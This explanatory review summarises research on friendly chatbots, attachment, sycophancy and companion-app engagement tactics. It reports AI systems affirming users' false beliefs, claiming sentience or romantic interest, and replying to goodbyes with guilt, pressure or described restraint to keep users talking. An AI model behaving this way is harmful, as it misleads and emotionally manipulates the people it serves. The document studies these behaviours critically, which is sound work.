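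About 1.4% of the discussions raised addiction. That figure is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because Noshin and colleagues searched for posts about sycophancy, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write them. A few users had stopped having personal conversations with AI altogether. One described accepting the flattery out of loneliness, coming to value it, and then resolving never again to talk to a chatbot as a companion or ask it for recommendations. Others stopped the personal conversations but kept using chatbots for practical tasks, so a company that counted only active users would not have noticed the change.

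## Friendliness: attachment that grows while enjoyment fades

In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warmer tone made no significant difference to how much people wanted to return to a chatbot, but the experiment captured only first impressions. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute followed people who talked to a friendly or a cold chatbot every weekday for a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they report that people initially found the friendly chatbot more engaging than the cold one, but much of that difference gradually disappeared, while the friendly chatbot's users became sadder about parting from it. They interpret this using an idea from research on drug addiction, that how much people want something can diverge from how much they like it.

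### Wanting and liking

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence for a theory they proposed in 1993. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes some people's brains react more and more strongly to reminders of the drug, so they want it more without enjoying it more.

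Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brains. These rats never ate or drank on their own, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they showed the usual facial signs of pleasure. In another experiment, cocaine users kept choosing a button that delivered a very low dose, while insisting it gave them only a placebo. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that Robinson and Berridge write "wanting" in quotation marks because it need not involve a conscious goal.

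The theory doesn't require liking to fall. In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time but liked it about as much as before.

An older theory holds that the pleasure of a drug sets off an unpleasant counter-reaction that grows with repetition, until people take the drug mainly to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason, but they object that people become addicted to cocaine even though its withdrawal symptoms are weak, and that people relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

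Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, applied the distinction to social media. They asked 411 people aged 18 to 30 how much they enjoyed it and how strongly they felt urges to use it. Enjoyment predicted hours of use slightly better than urges did, but urges were much better at predicting how often people checked their accounts and how many symptoms of problematic use they reported. If chatbots are similar, a company might find more signs of problematic use by counting visits than by counting minutes. People were surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether urges lead to frequent checking or the other way round. While 30% believed they were addicted, only 6% reached the questionnaire's threshold.

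### Adjusting friendliness inside a model

A researcher can make a chatbot friendlier by writing instructions for it, but the control is rough, and a user can undo the effect by asking for a different manner. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the numbers inside a model while it was running. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. If *h* is an activation and *v* is the steering vector, the model carries on with

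*h* + *λv*

in place of *h*. The multiplier *λ* sets the strength. A positive value makes the replies friendlier, a negative value makes them colder, and zero leaves the model as it was.

To find *v*, the team used about 16,000 pairs of replies written by language models. In each pair, the first reply sought a relationship with the user and the second avoided one. Training adjusted *v* until adding it made the first reply more likely and the second less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. Training did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the team chose one whose weights anyone can download.

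The trials used five doses, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. If a user mentions an exam tomorrow, the chatbot might list revision techniques at −1, while at 1 it might say that it could never sleep before exams either.

In a preliminary study, friendliness ratings from 297 people rose steadily with the dose, and the replies remained coherent. The doses were also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a change of manner partway through a conversation, the steered model's score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given their manner through written instructions.

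The vector also made the model more sycophantic. As the multiplier increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials, the model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the effects of the friendly doses may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with people more.

Kirk and colleagues also used the doses as a scale for other companies' models. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model of 2025 matched the steered Llama at a multiplier of about 0.27, roughly halfway between the unmodified model and the milder friendly dose. These scores rest on one automated judge and one reply per prompt. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in flattery or agreement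 since 2024, so chatbots may have become more relationship-seeking without flattering users more.

### The two trials

For the main trial, the team recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, between April and June 2025. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the trial. In the second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session, and most answered follow-up questions about a month later.

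Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the five doses. They also randomised whether the conversations were about the person's own emotional life or British government policy, and whether the chatbot could use memory of earlier conversations.

In the main trial, people rated the chatbot after every conversation. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment, such as how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of attachment.

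The table compares the two friendly doses with the two cold ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure in the main trial | Friendly minus cold |
| --- | --- |
| Likeable | +7.4 |
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
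| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

The comparison does not include the unmodified model. If a company made an ordinary chatbot somewhat warmer, the change would be smaller than the one from cold to friendly, and the effects would probably be smaller too.

### What changed over four weeks

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Fading enjoyment of the friendly models accounted for only about half of this change. Their ratings fell by roughly 3 points over the month, while the cold models' ratings rose by slightly more.

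People felt about 2.5 points more positive after talking to a friendly model than after talking to a cold one, but the friendly models' effect on mood also shrank over the weeks.

A company that asked people to compare the models after one conversation would have overestimated the friendly model's lasting appeal almost threefold. Annotators who rank single replies, like those Meta employs, judge even earlier. Meta's week-long tests on users would have caught only the start of the decline.

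Sadness at parting grew over the same period, by about 1.9 points a week across all five doses and faster with the friendlier ones. The gap between the coldest and friendliest doses widened by an estimated 3.7 points from the first Friday to the last. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. People felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, although those with a friendly model still felt more understood on average than those with a cold one.

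At the end, people who had used a friendly model said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional conversations also raised this likelihood, by 7.5 points compared with conversations about policy. Among people who had only one session, neither friendliness nor topic had a clear effect a month later.

Friendliness did not improve people's emotional or social health. The team measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and social connection before and after the month, and combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. Friendliness changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, so any benefit or harm must have been very small. Its effect on social health was also close to zero.

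The subject of the conversations made a slight difference to emotional health. People who spent the month discussing their emotional lives ended it 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group improved and the emotional group stayed about the same. Talking about feelings therefore probably did no harm, but spending the ten minutes on policy may have been better for them.

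### Why moderate friendliness had the strongest effect

The milder friendly dose, 0.5, produced the highest ratings for engagement, the strongest attachment and the greatest interest in future companionship. At the full dose of 1, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in the same way.

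If this is right, a company has little to gain by making its chatbot as friendly as possible. But a company that tests several versions and keeps the one users like best will tend to settle on moderate friendliness, which is also where attachment is strongest. The typical model of 2025 was already moving toward that level.

Surprisingly, memory didn't make the chatbot more engaging or likeable, though it did make it seem somewhat more like a friend. Friendliness could also make a chatbot seem to have memory. Among people whose chatbot had none, those with a friendly model rated it 13 points higher on whether it seemed to recall earlier conversations.

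### The goodbye test

People may say they are sad out of politeness, so the researchers also tested their behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. The pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money.

In the main trial, 44% chose to say goodbye. They had reported more sadness about parting than the rest, averaging 65.6 compared with 35.9, so the test does seem to measure something related to attachment.

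Farewells were most common at moderate friendliness, but on average the friendly models drew no clearly higher rate than the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of friendliness. It is unclear why so many people said goodbye to the coldest model, though curiosity may explain some of it.

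Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but the figure behind this is an odds ratio. Given that 44% said goodbye in the month-long main trial, the ratio implies that about 28% did in the single-session trial, so farewells were roughly one and a half times as common after a month. The researchers also didn't assign people at random between the two trials. Those who had kept up twenty conversations may have been more patient, or more willing to complete an optional task, than those who had turned up once.

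### People who wanted the chatbot more and liked it less

Because averages can hide large differences between people, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each person: liking, based on daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting, based on weekly ratings of sadness. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of people |
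| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the last group's pattern as a sign of dependency forming. About 25% of people who talked to a friendly model fell into this group, compared with about 21% of those who talked to a cold one. That is one extra case for every 23 people who used a friendly model instead of a cold one. The difference was larger between people who used friendly models for emotional conversations (about 27%) and people who used cold models to discuss policy (about 18%), with one extra case for every 11 people.

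The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, which may make the friendly models look worse than they are. For example, a woman whose liking for a friendly chatbot falls from 80 to 77 while her sadness rises from 30 to 35 would be in the worrying group. A man whose liking for a cold chatbot rises from 60 to 63, with the same rise in sadness, would not, although she still likes hers far more than he likes his. Friendly models started with higher ratings and had further to fall. Sadness also rose in general near the end of the study, so anyone who grew slightly bored was quite likely to be placed in this group.

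### Companions as something to lean on and something to look after

Why people should feel sad about losing software is a question for a different part of psychology. De Freitas argues that attachment theory answers it. The theory began as an account of the bond between infants and the people who care for them, and psychologists later extended it to adults. It describes four signs of attachment, and De Freitas finds some evidence of each among users of companion apps:

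- **Staying close.** In interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app every day, and some kept it open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users placed ChatGPT below every human relationship.
- **Distress at separation.** After Replika removed erotic role play, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and often spoke of losing the companion altogether. The change to GPT-5 provoked a milder reaction among ChatGPT users.
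- **Comfort in distress.** In one experiment, a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger did. In another, texting a randomly chosen person every day worked better than texting a chatbot.
- **Confidence to explore.** A six-week trial of a wellness companion found that students felt more connected to their university. De Freitas regards the evidence for this sign as the weakest.

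Replika users also expected that losing their companion would disappoint them about as much as losing another app or a car, but that they would mourn it more than any other technology. Of the losses they considered, they expected to mourn only a pet more. Boles (2026) likewise reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality.

De Freitas thinks AI companions attract unusually strong attachment because they are always available, seem to understand, and rarely criticise. A friend may do the last two, but can't always be available. This attachment isn't necessarily bad, since reliable support can help people. De Freitas is more concerned about companions that change abruptly or respond badly in a crisis, which may leave users anxious and seeking reassurance.

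The more original part of De Freitas's argument is about caregiving, the motive to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed. A companion that says it is lonely invites the user to look after it. If it pleads when the user tries to go, as several apps do, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning something that appears to need them. De Freitas presents this as unique to AI companions, but also lists people and pets as things that elicit care. AI companions are unusual because a company can decide when they will seem upset.

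Researchers have yet to test two predictions of this account. First, if an experiment made people more attached to a companion, its displays of distress should keep them talking longer. Second, guilt and a sense of responsibility towards the companion should partly explain why some users see less of other people, even after accounting for the comfort they get from it.

The goodbyes in Kirk and colleagues' test might reflect caregiving as well as loss. Participants believed the chatbot was about to be shut down, and those with friendly models rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed. Some may have said goodbye for the chatbot's sake, though the researchers did not ask them about this.

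Other psychologists doubt that these bonds are attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that the connections can matter a great deal to people, but conclude that the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Much of De Freitas's evidence comes from people who already use Replika, or who post about it, and they may have been looking for a bond from the start.

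### Whether this amounts to dependence

The month-long trial measured one sign of dependence, distress when access ends, and found that it was mild. Such distress doesn't necessarily mean dependence, since people can also be sad when a holiday or an evening class ends.

The timing of the question could account for much of the rise in sadness across all five doses. On the first three Fridays, people said how they felt about a break until Monday. On the last, they answered the same question about the end of the whole study, which was also the end of a small job paying £12 an hour plus bonuses. The timing can't explain the difference between friendly and cold models, because everyone faced the same ending on the same pay.

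That difference is real but small. On a 100-point scale, six points could separate answers of 42 and 48, both lukewarm responses to a statement about feeling sad.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Robinson and Berridge describe wanting as an urge that reminders trigger and that can persist without distress. Sadness when something stops is closer to withdrawal, and the older withdrawal theory predicts that pleasure will weaken while distress grows. The question about seeking AI companionship in future is closer to wanting in the everyday sense, but it measures a considered intention, and someone who intends to quit can still have a strong urge. Kirk and colleagues didn't test how people reacted to reminders of the chatbot, such as its icon on a phone.

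The trial also could not show whether friendliness makes people use a chatbot more, because the researchers fixed the number of conversations and their approximate length, and paid people to have them. Each person spent at most about three and a half hours with the chatbot over the month, and some Replika users spend that long in a day. People at greater risk may respond differently, but there is little evidence so far about who they are. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a follow-up of an earlier study, found no strong evidence that people told to use AI for social and emotional purposes were more vulnerable to problematic use later. High motivation and heavy emotional use were better warning signs.

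The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which was much smaller than the leading models even in 2025. A newer chatbot might form a more convincing friendship and hold people's interest for longer, in which case the trial would understate attachment and overstate how quickly enjoyment fades. But people who have since grown used to friendly chatbots might respond less to them.

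## Honesty: what pleasing and prolonged conversations cost in accuracy

The steering vector that made Kirk and colleagues' chatbot friendlier also made it much more sycophantic, so some of the traits that attach people to a chatbot may also make it less truthful. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest pain is surely just stress. The chatbot could make a false statement, such as that chest pain at his age is never serious. It could give him accurate facts about stress but leave out the signs of a heart attack. Or it could feign concern by saying it has been worrying about him all day. A fact-checker would catch the false statement but could easily miss the omission, and could not check the claimed worry against any reference source.

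### Warmer models and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer manner makes a model less accurate. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared and rewrote the replies to be more empathetic, informal and validating while keeping the same content. They trained five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations. Then they compared each warm model with its original on questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

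On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often, a relative increase of about 60%. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The increase was smallest for trivia (4.9 points) and largest for medicine (8.6 points). The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the worst cases rather than averages.

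The gap also depended on what else the user said. The researchers gave each question an extra sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude to the chatbot or a mistaken belief about the answer.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
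| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's main example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" In a more dangerous case from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026), a warm model was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack and replied that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

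People who are sad and mistaken are among those a companion app is most likely to attract. But the size of the effect in commercial products is uncertain, because these users may not often ask factual questions while confiding in the app, and companies use more elaborate training than this.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked the warm models' general abilities. These models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except for Llama-8b, the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

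In the most informative check, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. They then made between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer, so retraining alone doesn't explain why the warm versions became less accurate. Asking a model to be warm through its system prompt also tended to reduce accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent.

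All five models date from 2024, although the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with Llama-8b and two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They used about ten times as many conversations and, for comparison, also trained the models on ChatGPT's unaltered replies, which the original study had not done.

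This neutral training often lowered accuracy at least as much as warm training did. DeepSeek's score on school mathematics fell from 82% to 55% after neutral training and to 59% after warm training. Llama's score on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% after either kind of training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests.

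Both findings may be right, because the models that stayed accurate after cold training were at least four times the size of those that neutral training harmed. Training on old ChatGPT conversations probably makes small models worse whatever the tone, so some of Llama-8b's extra errors may have little to do with warmth. The larger models' extra errors are harder to explain this way. Neither study retrained a leading model from 2026.

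### Misleading people with true facts

A chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false, as happened in a number game in Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. The 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated their confidence. They did this again after each of two more sequences, which GPT-5.1 supplied. Someone who guessed "add two each time" might then see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out. Both fit the real rule, that all the numbers were even.

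| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, within the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they stopped believing their wrong answer. People who used the chatbot without special instructions became slightly more confident in theirs. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule. The choice of sequences therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise.

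The comparison may make the random sequences look slightly better than they were. About 16% of the people who saw them never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, and the people who dropped out may have been the most confused. The game was also short and had no stakes.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that this can happen to people who reason perfectly but wrongly assume that the examples are impartial. If a chatbot draws its examples from whatever each person already believes, everyone tends to become more certain, but the share of people who are right stays the same on average.

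### How an ideal reasoner goes wrong

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and colleagues model a whole conversation in which the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies influence each other. An ideal Bayesian adjusts her beliefs by exactly the right amount for each piece of evidence, given what she assumes about its source.

Suppose vaccines are safe, and 60% of the relevant facts point towards safety while 40% point towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the percentages would be reversed. A fact that points towards danger is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so each one a user hears multiplies the odds she gives to danger by 1.5, and each reassuring fact divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, one worrying fact raises the probability she gives to danger to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%.

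In each round, she states an opinion, choosing each view with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts and tells her one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic but truthful one picks a fact that supports what she just said, if there is one. When she says vaccines are dangerous, it has no supporting fact only if both facts suggest they are safe, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. She therefore hears a worrying fact 64% of the time. When she says vaccines are safe, she hears a worrying fact only if both facts are worrying, which happens 16% of the time.

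| Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Chance of a worrying fact from an impartial chatbot | Chance from a truthful sycophant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 69% | 40% | 49% |
| 77% | 40% | 53% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% |

At first, the two chatbots are equally likely to worry her. But if she hears three more worrying facts than reassuring ones, she becomes 77% sure of the mistaken belief, and from then on the sycophant is more likely to strengthen that belief than to weaken it. With an impartial chatbot, the evidence always tends to correct her. She needs to hear twelve more worrying facts than reassuring ones to become 99% sure, so a long conversation is much more dangerous than a short one.

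Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every reply and could invent facts, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false belief. This happened less often when the chatbot could state only facts, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot, even if only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

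A user who suspects the bias does better. In this version of the model, she knows how a sycophantic chatbot selects facts and estimates from the replies how often this one is sycophantic. If it flatters her most of the time, she discounts what it tells her and stays undecided. Moderate flattery is harder to detect. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts misled these wary users more often than one that made things up, probably because a selection of true facts looks more like ordinary evidence.

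The chatbot in this model only agrees with her. It has no goal of persuading her of anything, so her false certainty is a side effect. The emotional-support chatbot, by contrast, exaggerates people's needs to keep them talking.

The model assumes that she learns from nobody else, which is its most important simplification. Most people who worry about vaccines can also ask a doctor, and one conversation with a doctor might undo several rounds with the chatbot. The people at greatest risk are probably those who have stopped discussing the subject with anyone else. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even slanted advice can inform people.

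### Romance, claims of sentience and long conversations

Some of the people in Moore and colleagues' chat logs seem to have reached that point. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers had a language model label each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or suicidal thoughts. In a check of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human readers on 78% of them.

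In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or to be sentient. One told a user that it believed in them "with every ounce of my soul". Whether a machine could be conscious is an open question. But a model trained on human writing can produce such a sentence whether or not it feels anything, so the sentence is not good evidence that it has feelings. All 19 people still wrote as though the chatbot were sentient. One user had it describe its own personality, then pasted the description into new conversations to bring the same character back.

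Moore and colleagues then examined which messages came before long stretches of conversation. For each message, they used a regression to predict the logarithm of the number of remaining messages, based on whether the message had a certain feature and how far through the conversation it appeared. A coefficient of 0.69 for a feature predicts about twice as many remaining messages, because *e*<sup>0.69</sup> is about 2.

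After the user or the chatbot sent a romantic message, more than twice as many messages followed, on average, as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, over 50% more followed.

Declarations of love may keep people talking, but there are other explanations for the longer conversations. Someone who has fallen for a chatbot will both talk to it for longer and draw more romantic replies from it. Romantic role play may also take more messages than most other uses of a chatbot, whoever suggests it.

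Long conversations could also produce the romance, for instance if a chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. The researchers took account of each message's position, but this doesn't rule out that explanation because they used relative position. At the halfway point, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one of 20 has only 10. If romance is more common in very long conversations, romantic messages will have more messages after them even if they don't prolong the conversation. An experiment that randomly varied whether the chatbot returned a user's affection would help show which causes which, though it would be hard to run safely with people like these.

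A follow-up, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), used logs from 19 people to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them lasted longer. The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This is plausible because a chatbot's input includes the conversation so far, with any grand claims it has already made. Starting a new conversation might help, unless the user pastes in text that restores the old character.

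Tests of newer models suggest that agreement builds up in ordinary conversations too. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who kept pressing for the answer they wanted, over five messages each. Of the sycophantic failures their automated judge cited, 94% came after the chatbot's first reply, compared with the 80% expected if failures were spread evenly over five replies. The simulated users also had more time to apply pressure by the later rounds, so the increase may be due to their persistence rather than the length of the conversation.

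### Training for warmth and accuracy together

A good doctor can be kind and still tell a patient something unwelcome, so there is no obvious reason a chatbot couldn't. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm will reduce its accuracy. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

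Shi and colleagues tried something similar with 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, the tone varied by subject: direct for mathematics, firm towards mistaken opinions, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the earlier damage disappeared in both versions. The all-warm Llama model lost only one point in mathematics and none on trivia or common misconceptions.

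But uniform warmth still lowered honesty scores. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the uniformly warm versions of Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek scored 27%, 22% and 55%, down from 50%, 31% and 68% before training. The versions with a varied tone scored 42%, 51% and 62%. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but varied tone did better than uniform warmth in all three models. Varied tone did much less to reduce sycophancy. Even the most improved model, Llama, gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time when it had to choose.

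Warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate because models represent them in similar ways. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used steering vectors on Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Reducing sycophancy from 85 to 46 on a 100-point scale also cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector as well brought warmth back only to 30, because the two vectors partly cancelled each other out. When the researchers first transformed the vectors so that each changed only one trait, warmth recovered to about 43, with sycophancy at 51.5. Adding warmth alone barely changed sycophancy, which was already at 85 and had little room to rise.

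*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that training models with a less agreeable persona made them safer and warmer than before, though their scores on a general-knowledge test fell modestly.

The best evidence on current models comes from changing their instructions rather than their training. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models on 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy and 110 that tested whether the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respected their choices. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the first set. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy sharply but made many of them cold. The researchers also tested four of the models with a more balanced prompt that called for firmness about facts and proportionate warmth.

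| Model and system prompt | Sycophantic failures | Failures to respond properly to the user's feelings or choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | under 2% |

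The balanced prompt made both models much less sycophantic without making them cold, so companies could probably reduce sycophancy a good deal and keep a friendly manner. The accuracy-first prompt still produced the fewest sycophantic failures, so some conflict between warmth and accuracy remains. The balanced prompt may also work less well elsewhere, because the researchers wrote it with their own scoring rules in mind and tested it on simulated users.

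None of those scoring rules penalises a chatbot for claiming to have feelings. A model could therefore get a perfect score for correcting a user's mistake and acknowledging their distress, even if it also told them how much it had missed them. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop producing messages that misrepresent their sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in the user. A chatbot that followed this advice could still tell a frightened user that their fear makes sense.

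## Replies that delay a goodbye, and other hooks in the conversation

A chatbot that claims to have feelings can also claim to be hurt when the user wants to stop. This is one kind of engagement hook, which is anything in a reply, beyond what the user asked for, that prolongs the conversation or encourages the user to return. Hooks are easiest to study just after a goodbye, because the user has made clear they want to leave.

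### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

In a preliminary study by De Freitas and colleagues, nearly a quarter of the users of three companion apps told the chatbot they were leaving instead of just closing the app. They were more likely to do so after a long conversation. Many people in Kirk and colleagues' trial also said goodbye when they could simply have finished.

De Freitas and colleagues then audited six apps. In each test, a simulated user exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified all 1,200.

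In the five commercial companion apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. (An earlier version of the paper by De Freitas and colleagues gave 43%.) The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The average gives every app equal weight, so it isn't the chance that a typical user would get such a reply. The wellness app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas says in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that manipulative replies were far more common than the team had expected.

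| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving will hurt the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out: there is something worth staying for | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
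| Restraint: the user can't leave without permission | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous topic | 3.2% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

### What people do when a chatbot asks them to stay

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie. A message then told them the required time was over and asked them to send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

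| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues summarise the effect as an increase of up to 14 times, a ratio that is large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a plain goodbye. The most effective hook added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, or about 9%.

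People also stayed for different reasons depending on the reply. After the "before you go" hook, their messages averaged about five words, and many were questions such as "Sure what is it?" After the restraint reply, their messages averaged ten words, and some people argued, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?"

The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, 50 for each tactic. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, the person was polite, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. Others were less kind. One person whose chatbot had said that it existed solely for them wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol."

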